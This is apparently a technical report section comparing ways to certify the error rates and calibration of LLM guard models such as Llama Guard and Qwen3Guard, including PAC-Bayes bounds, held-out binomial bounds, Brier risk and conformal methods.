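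In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors developed a widely used version that learns the mean and standard deviation of every weight by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet and colleagues applied it to an image network on CIFAR-10, with 60 or 70 per cent of the available training data in $S_1$. The random classifier had a test error of 11.3 per cent and a certificate of 14.0 per cent, with a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats.

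A divergence this small means the posterior barely changed after the first stage. Nearly all the learning took place on $S_1$, and $S_2$ mostly served to test the result. Akinwande and colleagues cite Lotfi and co-authors' argument that many bounds with data-dependent priors are really validation bounds. This is a fair objection if the aim is to explain why neural networks generalise, but the certificate is just as useful to an operator.

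The method can give very tight certificates when it works. *Sample Compression Unleashed*, by Bazinet and colleagues, compared it with Pick-To-Learn on handwritten digits, using a cross-entropy loss capped at 11.5. The certificate was 0.011 with random weights and 0.83 with Pick-To-Learn. Optimising the bound directly lets training balance errors against the KL divergence, a balance that Pick-To-Learn cannot control.

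They chose not to use it for DistilBERT because learning a mean and a standard deviation for each weight would have doubled the number of trained parameters, to 132 million. Doubling is less of a problem for an adapter. The smallest LoRA adapter on Llama Guard 3 1B would go from about 0.7 million to 1.4 million trained parameters, still a tiny fraction of the backbone.

Estimating the empirical risk of the random classifier takes more computation, because each random draw of the weights normally needs its own pass over the sample. With 5,000 draws on BeaverTails, a guard model would have to give 1.5 billion verdicts. Fewer draws leave more uncertainty, which the certificate must include. At an error rate of 15 per cent, this uncertainty adds about 1.4 percentage points with 5,000 draws, 3.2 with 1,000 and 11 with 100.

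For a large sample, drawing a new adapter for each text and making a single pass takes less compute. The average loss is still an unbiased estimate of $\hat R_{S_2}(Q)$, and there are as many independent draws as texts. Generating a few hundred thousand random numbers takes little time compared with running a model with billions of parameters. The compute needed to estimate the risk is therefore probably not a serious obstacle for guard models with LoRA.

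Olivier Catoni's localised priors avoid splitting the sample. They give more weight to classifiers with low true risk. Nobody can compute such a prior, because the true risk is unknown, but the prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the PAC-Bayes proof still applies. One can then bound the unknown KL divergence using quantities computed from the sample. This removes some of the penalty for considering many bad classifiers, but the operator still needs a posterior from which randomly drawn classifiers perform well.

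An operator who wants consistent verdicts still has to transfer the certificate from the random classifier to a fixed adapter, for instance by measuring how often the two disagree. This can make the certificate much looser. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 14.0 per cent for the random classifier to 28.1 per cent for the fixed network, whose test error was 5.8 per cent.

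## Why not certify with a held-out test set?

For most operators, a held-out test is the better choice. On all four benchmarks that Lamb and colleagues use, it gives a lower certificate than PAC-Bayes. The certified classifier is also more accurate, because plain LoRA does not have to be compressed. The main advantage of PAC-Bayes is that an operator can reuse the same sample as often as they like.

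### Three bounds from one test

Suppose a classifier makes $k$ errors on $m$ labelled examples that played no part in training or choosing it. Under 0–1 loss, the number of errors has a binomial distribution. The exact bound, a one-sided form of the interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson devised, is the largest error rate at which so few errors would still have probability at least $\beta$:

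$$\bar p=\max\left\{p:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom mi p^i(1-p)^{m-i}\ge\beta\right\}.$$

If the true risk is above this value, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is below $\beta$, so the bound fails with probability at most $\beta$. The other two are the earlier kl and Hoeffding bounds for a classifier fixed in advance, with $k/m$ as the empirical risk and $m$ as the sample size. Both are looser than the exact bound, but they also cover losses with values between 0 and 1.

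With plain LoRA, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard misclassified 17 of Egida's 196 test examples, or 8.7 per cent. This is the lowest test error among six LoRA adapters, so the choice of adapter depended partly on the test set. A union bound accounts for this selection by replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/6$. An operator who also used the test set to pick the best of the five guard models would be choosing among 30 candidates, so the bound would need $\beta/30$.

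| Held-out bound, 17 errors in 196 | Fixed in advance | Best of 6 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.162 |
| kl | 0.144 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Hoeffding | 0.174 | 0.197 | 0.214 |

With LoRA-GT, the same guard model has a PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.361 and a test error of 17.3 per cent. Its 34 errors on the same test give an exact held-out certificate of 0.224. Switching to plain LoRA lowers the held-out certificate to 0.147, even after correcting for the choice among six candidates. Most of the difference between 0.361 and 0.147 therefore comes from the bound.

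The held-out method uses 196 more labels than PAC-Bayes. If the operator also used those labels for PAC-Bayes, for 988 in total, and the training error stayed the same, the certificate would still be about 0.34.

The next table gives the same comparison for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on every dataset. The held-out figures use the kl bound, adjusted for six configurations.

| Dataset | Test examples | LoRA test error | LoRA held-out certificate | LoRA-GT PAC-Bayes certificate |
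|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 196 | 0.097 | 0.175 | 0.360 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 336 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.265 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,925 | 0.112 | 0.136 | 0.178 |
| BeaverTails | 33,396 | 0.141 | 0.147 | 0.169 |

The other four guard models give the same result. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the held-out certificate for LoRA is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate for LoRA-GT.

### How many labels does PAC-Bayes save?

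Lamb and colleagues argue that safety labels are scarce, so an operator should be able to train on all of them. We can work out how much this is worth. If a classifier has the same error rate on both samples, a kl bound from $m$ held-out examples equals the PAC-Bayes certificate from $n$ training examples when

$$\frac mn=\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(\xi(n)/\beta)}.$$

A PAC-Bayes certificate is about as informative as a held-out test on a few per cent of the labels. The fraction is 3.5 per cent for the 115-bit LoRA-GT code on Egida, 3.4 per cent for the same code on BeaverTails, and 1.2 per cent for the 335-bit code on Aegis.

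The fraction barely depends on $n$, which weakens the argument that scarce labels are a reason to avoid a held-out test. With fewer labels, a held-out test becomes less precise, but the penalty for the adapter's code grows in the same proportion.

Lamb and colleagues compared the two certificates by holding out between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the training data. When the held-out set was very small, the PAC-Bayes certificate was lower by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. This is to be expected, since 1 per cent of Egida is eight examples. The held-out certificate became lower when around 10 per cent of the data was held out on those two datasets, and around 1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other throughout.

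The result for Aegis agrees with the formula. On the small datasets, the held-out bound needed more data than the formula predicts, probably in part because error is higher on new examples than on training examples. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on Egida, error is 17.3 per cent on new examples and about 15 per cent on training examples, which raises the break-even point from 3.5 to 4.4 per cent, or 35 examples.

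An operator who holds out labels has no reason to compress the adapter, though, and plain LoRA needs an even smaller test set. Two errors in 15 examples give an exact bound of 0.363, about the same as the PAC-Bayes certificate for LoRA-GT. A classifier with an error rate of 8.7 per cent makes two errors or fewer in 15 examples about 86 per cent of the time. Setting aside 15 of Egida's 792 labels would therefore usually be enough to match that certificate, and training on only the other 777 would be very unlikely to make the adapter noticeably worse.

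A larger held-out set leaves less data for training, but LoRA could lose a lot of accuracy before its certificate rose to 0.361. With a fifth of the 792 labels held out, its error rate would have to rise from 9 to about 27 per cent, which is probably worse than the model's error rate without fine-tuning.

### Very small samples

PAC-Bayes should do best when examples are so scarce that holding any out does significant harm. Foong and colleagues tested this on their one-dimensional problems with 30 or 60 points. For each bound, they trained a separate learning algorithm on 80,000 such problems to minimise that bound, then compared the results on 1,024 new ones. They also varied the share of points used for training before the held-out test or, for PAC-Bayes, for building the prior.

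The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than any held-out kl bound. But the exact binomial bound gave the lowest certificates, when the algorithm trained on 40 per cent of the points and tested on the rest. Foong and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. Even if the posterior equals the prior, the standard PAC-Bayes proof can at best match the held-out kl bound, which is looser than the exact binomial bound.

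The classifier with the best guarantee had a true error rate roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all the examples. An operator with 30 examples might reasonably prefer the PAC-Bayes classifier and accept a slightly weaker guarantee.

This trade-off doesn't arise for guard models at the sample sizes Lamb and colleagues used. With those samples, PAC-Bayes produces the less accurate classifier because it requires a very compact adapter. A guard model also works reasonably well before the operator fine-tunes it, so it presumably loses less accuracy from a slightly smaller training set than a classifier that has to learn the task from 12 examples.

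### The guard model before fine-tuning

The whole sample is a held-out test for the untuned guard model. In the rough estimates given earlier, untuned Llama Guard 3 8B appeared to beat the certified adapter on the two small datasets, and other published results allow a fuller comparison.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks without further training. On OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard 3 flagged 9.2 per cent of safe prompts and missed 21.5 per cent of unsafe ones. Since 31.1 per cent of the prompts were unsafe, its overall error rate was 13.0 per cent. On BeaverTails, it flagged only 4.0 per cent of safe responses but missed 46.0 per cent of unsafe ones, for an overall error rate of about 27 per cent.

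For Qwen3Guard, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores instead of error rates. If $\pi$ is the share of unsafe examples and $F$ is the F1 score as a fraction, the error rate is at most

$$\frac{2\pi(1-F)}{F},$$

with equality when the model misses nothing and all its errors are false alarms. The table uses this ceiling for Qwen3Guard, in whichever of its strict and loose modes scored higher, and charges the certificate for choosing between the two. It assumes that the published tests had the same share of unsafe examples as the operator's sample.

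| Dataset | Guard model | Untuned error | Untuned certificate | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Llama Guard 3 8B | 22.3% | 0.26 | 0.382 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 8B | 13.0% | 0.154 | 0.259 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | ≤ 17.9% | ≤ 0.209 | 0.258 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Qwen3Guard 4B | ≤ 14.9% | ≤ 0.176 | 0.298 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Qwen3Guard 8B | ≤ 14.3% | ≤ 0.170 | 0.265 |
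| BeaverTails | Llama Guard 3 8B | 27.3% | 0.275 | 0.200 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | ≤ 17.9% | ≤ 0.181 | 0.174 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen3Guard 4B | ≤ 17.1% | ≤ 0.173 | 0.174 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen3Guard 8B | ≤ 17.1% | ≤ 0.173 | 0.169 |

On OpenAI Moderation, the untuned model has the lower certificate in all four rows. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA-GT doesn't seem to have improved the classifier either, since its test error afterwards was 13.4 per cent. Plain LoRA reduced the error to 8.0 per cent, so the data contained useful information that the compact adapter didn't learn.

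The Egida figure, from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, is the least certain because it uses individual raters' labels instead of the majority vote. To disagree with the majority, the model has to disagree with at least two of the three raters, so its error against the majority can't be much more than 1.5 times 22.3 per cent, which is 33.5 per cent. Even with that error rate, the untuned certificate would be 0.377, just below the 0.382 for LoRA-GT.

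Fine-tuning with LoRA-GT clearly helps in only one row, Llama Guard 3 8B on BeaverTails, where it lowers the certificate by about 7 percentage points. The untuned model misses nearly half of the unsafe responses in that dataset, and the sample is large enough that the adapter's code adds very little to the certificate. For Qwen3Guard on BeaverTails, LoRA-GT lowers the certificate by less than a percentage point at best, and may raise it.

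These comparisons assume that the makers did not train their models on the benchmarks. The Qwen Team trained its model on 1.19 million examples, some of them human-annotated. If BeaverTails was among the sources, neither the untuned certificate nor the LoRA-GT certificate would be valid, because both require a backbone that is independent of the sample.

An operator with an unusual policy should expect a weaker baseline. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested guard models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. The benchmarks included everyday moral judgements, which guard models aren't designed for. Llama Guard 3 8B had an average false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent and missed 34.5 per cent of harmful items, for an overall error rate of about 20 per cent. Hu found that several guard models missed more harmful items outside the areas their documentation covers.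 Fine-tuning is more likely to be worthwhile in such cases, but the operator can still certify the result with a held-out test.

### Does a held-out bound leave something out?

Lamb and colleagues also object that a held-out bound depends only on the number of errors and the size of the test set. A thousand-bit adapter and a million-bit adapter with the same held-out error get the same certificate, so the bound does not help explain why some adapters generalise better than others.

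That point about explanation is fair, but it doesn't matter to an operator who wants to know the error rate. If two adapters do equally well on a large, fresh test, a longer file is little reason to give one of them a much worse guarantee.

### Choosing an adapter

The case for PAC-Bayes is stronger when the operator has to choose among many adapters, because recording the choice adds only a few bits to the code.

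Lamb and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among nine versions of LoRA-GT for training Llama Guard 3 1B. The first was to pick the version with the lowest certificate. The second was to train on 90 per cent of the data and pick the version with the lowest error on the remaining 10 per cent. Average test error over the four datasets was similar, at 21.7 per cent when choosing by certificate and 20.9 per cent when choosing by validation error. Choosing by certificate gave lower PAC-Bayes certificates, as expected, since it minimises them directly.

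This comparison omits the held-out bound that the validation examples provide. The last column below shows an estimate of that bound, which uses the kl bound with a correction for nine versions and assumes that the validation error equals the test error.

| Dataset | Certificate rule: test error | Certificate rule: PAC-Bayes | Validation rule: test error | Validation rule: PAC-Bayes | Validation rule: held-out |
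|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.204 | 0.394 | 0.168 | 0.568 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.170 | 0.366 | 0.29 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.287 | 0.316 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 0.31 |
| BeaverTails | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.22 |

The same validation examples can therefore be used to choose the adapter and certify it. This gives a better guarantee than the certificate rule on Egida and about the same guarantee on the other datasets.

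### Using the same test set again

A held-out bound is valid only if the operator accounts for every choice that the test set influenced. Suppose an operator tests 100 adapters, each with a true error rate of 15 per cent, on the 196 Egida test examples. If their errors are unrelated, the best-scoring adapter will make only about 17 errors. Without a correction, its exact bound is 0.127, which is below the true error rate. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/100$ gives a kl bound of 0.186, which is above it. The 100 must include every adapter tested, even those the operator abandoned.

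The correction for choosing among candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number. With 17 errors in 196 test examples, the operator could choose from a fixed list of more than $10^{15}$ adapters before the kl bound reached 0.361, the value of the PAC-Bayes certificate.

The union bound's correction grows much faster if the operator uses each test result to decide what to train next. The list of adapters is then no longer fixed in advance, so the bound has to cover every adapter that any sequence of results could have led to. If the operator learns only whether each new adapter beat the best so far, $b$ tests can lead to at most $2^b$ adapters, as with the comparison-based tuning described earlier. About 52 such comparisons would bring the kl bound close to 0.361. If the operator learns the exact number of errors each time, there are 197 possible results per test, and seven tests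 are enough to push the bound past 0.361. Seven tests would rarely cause nearly that much overfitting, but the union bound has to allow for the worst case and can't guarantee less.

A PAC-Bayes certificate doesn't have this problem. An operator can retrain on the same sample a thousand times, check the certificate after each attempt, and change the method in response. The penalty in the bound still depends only on the code length of the final adapter.

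An operator can also avoid most of the problem by splitting the labels into three parts, for training, comparing adapters and a single final test. Experiments on the first two parts don't touch the third, so the final test result needs no correction for selection. The result certifies only the exact adapter tested, so if the operator then retrains it on all the labels, the new adapter needs its own certificate.

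## What can be certified about the classifier's probabilities?

An operator can certify the squared error of a guard model's probabilities with the same PAC-Bayes bound used for its error rate. On the two small datasets, however, the certified values are no better than the squared error of a constant guess. For a system that blocks or escalates, it usually takes fewer labels to certify a property of its decisions, such as the false-alarm rate or the error rate among cases the model decides alone.

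### From tokens to a probability

Many systems use a guard model's probability that a text is unsafe, not just its verdict. They allow the text if the probability is low, block it if it is high, and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. Suppose that letting a harmful text through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking is then better whenever the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. If the texts that the model scores at 0.03 are really unsafe 15 per cent of the time, the system lets them all through when it should block them. The model's error rate does not reveal this, because it is normally measured at a threshold of 0.5.

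A generative guard model produces probabilities for tokens, which the operator has to convert into a probability for each verdict. Lamb and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the tokens that spell a verdict, then divide by the total for all the allowed verdicts. If the next token is "safe" with probability 0.60, "unsafe" with probability 0.20 and something else with probability 0.20, the probability of the verdict "unsafe" is $0.20/0.80=0.25$.

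Adjusting the threshold works badly for guard models that write out their reasoning first, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8 per cent of the scores from one such model, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, were almost exactly 0 or 1. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1 per cent, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches.

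### Brier risk and log loss

Let $p_h(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the label $z=1$. The Brier risk is the mean squared difference between the two:

$$R_{\text{Brier}}(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[(p_h(x)-z)^2\big].$$

If a text has a true chance $q$ of being unsafe, the expected squared error is lowest when the model outputs exactly $q$, so exaggerating the probability does not reduce it. The squared error is always between 0 and 1, so the PAC-Bayes bounds apply unchanged.

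Guard models normally train on log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, but the loss on a single example has no upper limit. It is 9.2 nats when the correct label gets a probability of 0.0001, and infinite when the probability is zero. No finite sample can rule out rare examples with enormous losses, so log loss cannot be certified without further assumptions.

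The usual remedy is to mix the model's probability with a little random guessing, as Lotfi and colleagues did for next-token prediction:

$$p'=(1-a)\,p+\frac a2.$$

Smoothing with parameter $a$ limits the log loss to at most $\ln(2/a)$, or 5.3 nats for $a=0.01$. One divides the losses by this maximum, computes the certificate and multiplies it by the maximum, which also multiplies the penalty. For the 92-bit adapter on 792 examples, an average log loss of 0.45 nats would give a certificate of 1.32 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 nats from always answering 0.5. Heavier smoothing with $a=0.2$ lowers the maximum loss but restricts every probability to between 0.1 and 0.9. At the same average loss, the certificate would still be about 0.90 nats. Clamping, which replaces probabilities outside a fixed range with the nearest allowed value, has the same trade-off.

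### What Brier risk is made of

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split Brier risk into three parts. Let $q$ be the true frequency of unsafe texts among those that receive the same probability $p_h$. Then

$$R_{\text{Brier}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_h-q)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(z)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Consider a made-up guard model that gives only three different probabilities to 100 responses, of which 30 are unsafe.

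| Stated probability | Responses | Unsafe | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |

The calibration term is $0.6\times0.05^2+0.2\times0.10^2+0.2\times0.15^2=0.008$. Resolution, which measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency of 0.30, is $0.6\times0.20^2+0.2\times0.10^2+0.2\times0.50^2=0.076$. Uncertainty is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, so the Brier risk is $0.008-0.076+0.21=0.142$.

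If 30% of responses are unsafe, a model that assigned every response a probability of 0.30 would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter. Its Brier risk would be 0.21, the lowest of any constant guess. In general, if a share $\pi$ of texts is unsafe, the best constant guess is $\pi$, with a Brier risk of $\pi(1-\pi)$.

### The Brier certificates

Lamb and colleagues certified Brier risk for the same five guard models and four datasets they used for the error rate. The test risks in the table are averages over the models.

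| Dataset | LoRA test risk | LoRA-GT test risk | LoRA-GT certificates | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.307–0.337 | 0.22–0.23 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.081 | 0.115 | 0.217–0.267 | 0.214 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.084 | 0.133 | 0.142–0.224 | 0.24–0.25 |
| BeaverTails | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.129–0.160 | 0.247 |

The Egida certificates are non-vacuous but uninformative, because they do not improve on the Brier risk of 0.25 obtained by always answering 0.5. On OpenAI Moderation, four of the five certificates are below 0.25, but none is below 0.214, the Brier risk of the best constant guess. All the certificates on Aegis and BeaverTails are informative.

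On OpenAI Moderation, the Brier results are weaker than the 0–1 certificates, which were all at least slightly below the error of a constant guess. For Llama Guard 3 8B, switching from 0–1 to Brier loss reduces the penalty for the adapter's code only from about 0.14 to 0.13, while the constant guess's loss, which the certificate must beat, falls by about a third, from 0.311 to 0.214.

On the small datasets, a held-out test gives much lower certificates than PAC-Bayes. With plain LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has a Brier risk of 0.078 on Egida's 196 test examples and 0.077 on the 336 from OpenAI Moderation. The kl bound, corrected for choosing among six versions, gives certificates of 0.151 and 0.130, which are both informative. The PAC-Bayes certificates for LoRA-GT are 0.320 and 0.236.

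An operator who wants certificates for both losses should also check that they apply to the same classifier. Lamb and colleagues chose the best adapter separately for each loss, and the two choices differed in 4 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Even with a single adapter, two certificates that each hold with 95 per cent confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 90 per cent confidence.

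### Bounding calibration error directly

Calibration error is the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the true frequency, $\mathbb{E}|p_h-q|$. In the example above it is 0.08. Its square is at most the calibration term, which in turn is at most the Brier risk, so a Brier certificate also limits calibration error:

$$\mathbb{E}|p_h-q|\le\sqrt{R_{\text{Brier}}}.$$

This limit is very loose. The best certificate in the table, 0.129, allows a calibration error of up to 0.36. A model could reach that limit by giving every safe text a 0.36 probability of being unsafe and every unsafe text 0.64. It would make no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but each probability would be off by 0.36.

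We can lower the limit if we know how much the labels disagree. If we interpret BeaverTails as we did earlier, conflicting labels mean that no classifier could have a Brier risk below about 0.092. At most 0.037 of the 0.129 can then come from poor calibration, which lowers the limit to 0.19. This lower limit relies on an interpretation of the published agreement rate, so it isn't a certificate.

Measuring calibration error directly is difficult because a guard model rarely gives exactly the same probability twice. The standard estimate, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average probability and observed frequency. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, point out that this estimate can be too low, because errors within a bin can cancel out, or too high,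 because random variation in the observed frequencies tends to inflate it. On average, ECE is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error.

For $B$ bins of equal width and $n$ test examples, they prove that the expected difference between ECE and the true error is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B}+\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln2}{n}}.$$

$L$ limits how fast the true frequency can change as the stated probability changes. With $L=1$ and the 33,396 BeaverTails test examples, the best choice is about 73 bins, and the difference is at most 0.082. With Egida's 196 examples, the best choice is 13 bins, and the difference is at most 0.46. The best number of bins grows as $n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples, and the bound on the difference shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so ten times as much data roughly halves the bound.

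An operator can avoid the assumption about $L$ by rounding the guard model's output to $B$ fixed values. Nothing can then cancel within a bin, and only the sampling error remains. Futami and Fujisawa's proof treats all the bins together, and a simple version of the argument gives a certificate. The error in each bin counts with a plus or a minus sign, so there are $2^B$ possible sign patterns. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the patterns and the adapters show that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the true calibration error exceeds the measured one by at most

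$$\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+B\ln2+\ln\frac1\beta\big)}{n}}.$$

The KL term is zero for a held-out test. The next table gives this margin for 15 output values. Its PAC-Bayes column uses the code lengths of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with LoRA-GT.

| Dataset | Held-out test | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
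| BeaverTails | 0.028 | 0.025 |

If the measured calibration error on BeaverTails were 0.10, either method would certify a calibration error below 0.13. The Brier certificate for the same model only guarantees that the calibration error is at most 0.37. On the two small datasets, neither method can certify good calibration with this many bins.

Older bounds are weaker because they treat each bin separately. *Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations* (2021) gives a bound whose margin is proportional to the number of bins. With 15 bins, that margin is 0.24 on the BeaverTails test set. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2024) proves a PAC-Bayes bound on the difference between ECE on the training sample and on a fresh test set of the same size. With the best choice of its free parameter, its margin is 2.8 times the margin in the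 formula above. Fujisawa and Futami note that the tighter binary-kl method seems hard to apply because ECE on a test set isn't an average of independent losses.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Most guard models are overconfident. Among the models Liu and colleagues tested, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4 per cent, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4 per cent. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1 per cent on prompts and 24.0 per cent on responses. On one benchmark, most of its predictions had a confidence above 90 per cent.

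A classifier can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9 per cent. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. For Llama Guard 3, ECE under jailbreak attacks was 17.1 per cent on responses from Qwen and 36.5 per cent on those from Koala. An operator therefore can't assume that a published ECE applies to a different chatbot.

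Liu and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 on blank responses, which should always count as safe. The average probability of "safe" was 62.9 per cent after a harmless prompt but only 16.4 per cent after a harmful one. The model was evidently classifying the prompt, even though its task was to classify the response.

The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 without changing which verdict is more likely. Fitting $T$ on a separate benchmark reduced Llama Guard 3's average ECE on responses from 24.0 to 22.0 per cent but left it at 16.1 per cent on prompts. Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence, but it can't distinguish harmful texts from safe ones when the model confidently gives both the same verdict.

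Newer guard models do better, though their figures come from different benchmarks and aren't directly comparable.

- ResponseGuard, the model that *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* introduces, gives a verdict in a single pass without writing out any reasoning. It has an ECE of 4.3 per cent, which temperature scaling reduces to 1.5.
- Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard model to measure how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the words of a text. Its ECE was 8.75 per cent, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard.
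- *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to be more robust to changes in wording, which reduced ECE for Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35 to 40 per cent.

These are all measurements, and temperature scaling doesn't turn them into guarantees. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that better average calibration gives no finite-sample limit on the false-positive rate at a particular threshold.

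### Guarantees for systems that can abstain

A guard model that can pass difficult cases to someone else mainly needs to avoid confident mistakes. *UniGuard* (2026) penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence during training, since a person can still review an uncertain case. The table compares guarantees for systems of this kind. All but conformal decision theory assume that the labelled examples come from the same source as future traffic.

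| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee covers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective classification | Error rate among answered cases | 95% of labelled samples | Held-out labels |
| Learn then Test | One or more chosen risks | 95% of labelled samples | Held-out labels |
| Conformal p-values | False-alarm rate | Average over samples and new texts | Held-out safe examples |
| Conformal risk control | Rate of a chosen kind of harm | Average over samples and new texts | Held-out labels |
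| Conformal decision theory | Long-run average loss | Any sequence of cases | Feedback during use |
| PAC-Bayes with abstention | Error rate among answered cases | 95% of training samples | Training labels |

In selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. When ResponseGuard abstained on the least confident half of its cases, its error rate fell from 17.2 per cent on all cases to 5.5 per cent on those it answered. If the operator fixes the threshold in advance, the answered cases form an ordinary held-out test set. The kl bound on the error rate would then be 8.4 per cent for a model that answered 500 of 1,000 labelled examples with an error rate of 5.5 per cent, and 20 per cent for one that answered all 1,000 with an error rate of 17.2 per cent.

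Trying many thresholds and keeping the best normally requires a correction. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids this by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest downwards, and stopping at the first that fails. A threshold passes if the upper bound on its error rate is below the target. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent however many thresholds follow.

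The choice of bound matters because the strictest thresholds leave few answered cases. For a target of 5 per cent, the Hoeffding bound in that work requires 738 answers without error, while the exact binomial bound requires 59. The operator should also start the search at a threshold that leaves enough answered cases to pass.

**Learn then Test**, by Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors, extends the idea to other settings and risks. As *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, the method tests the null hypothesis that a candidate threshold's risk is above the target, and keeps only the thresholds for which it rejects that hypothesis. For a guard model with separate thresholds for allowing and blocking, one could test 100 pairs of thresholds this way, with the same union-bound correction as for choosing among 100 adapters.

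**Conformal prediction.** *ConformalGuard* uses conformal prediction to control false alarms. The operator collects scores for $m$ safe examples that played no part in training. The p-value of a new text is the share of scores at least as high as its own, counting the new text itself:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{safe examples with a score at least as high}\}}{m+1}.$$

The system flags the text if $p\le\alpha$. A safe new text is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ scores, so the chance of flagging it is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. sampling. The model's probabilities needn't be calibrated, since only their ranking matters. Temperature scaling therefore wouldn't change which texts the system flags.

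The guarantee is an average over the safe examples and the new text. With $\alpha=0.05$, about one in twenty samples of 199 safe examples gives a system whose true false-alarm rate is nearly 8 per cent or higher. An operator who wants 95 per cent confidence for one system should use the binomial bound instead. The guarantee also does not cover missed harmful texts. Limiting those requires the same procedure on unsafe examples, and a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 of them.

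**Conformal risk control.** *CORA* (2026) applies this to software agents that operate a phone. The agent carries out an action only if its estimated risk is at most $\tau$. The operator picks the largest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\big(\text{harmful actions carried out in the sample}+1\big)\le\alpha.$$

With 792 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, this rule allows up to 38 harmful actions in the sample. The limit is a share of all proposed actions, not of those carried out. A guard model using the same rule could allow everything and stay within a 5 per cent limit if only 4 per cent of its traffic were harmful. Selective risk is the better measure for an operator who wants to trust each "safe" verdict.

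*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites "Trust or Escalate", by Jaehun Jung and co-authors, in which a weak judge passes a case to a stronger one when it lacks confidence. The method guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with human judgements on the cases that some judge answers, with a chosen confidence over the random draw of the calibration sample. If every judge's error rate on the cases it answers is at most 5 per cent, so is the error rate over all answered cases. The stronger judge sees only cases that the weaker one passed on, which are probably harder than average, so the operator has to test the stronger judge's threshold on cases of that kind. The operator also has to split the allowed chance that the guarantee fails between the judges.

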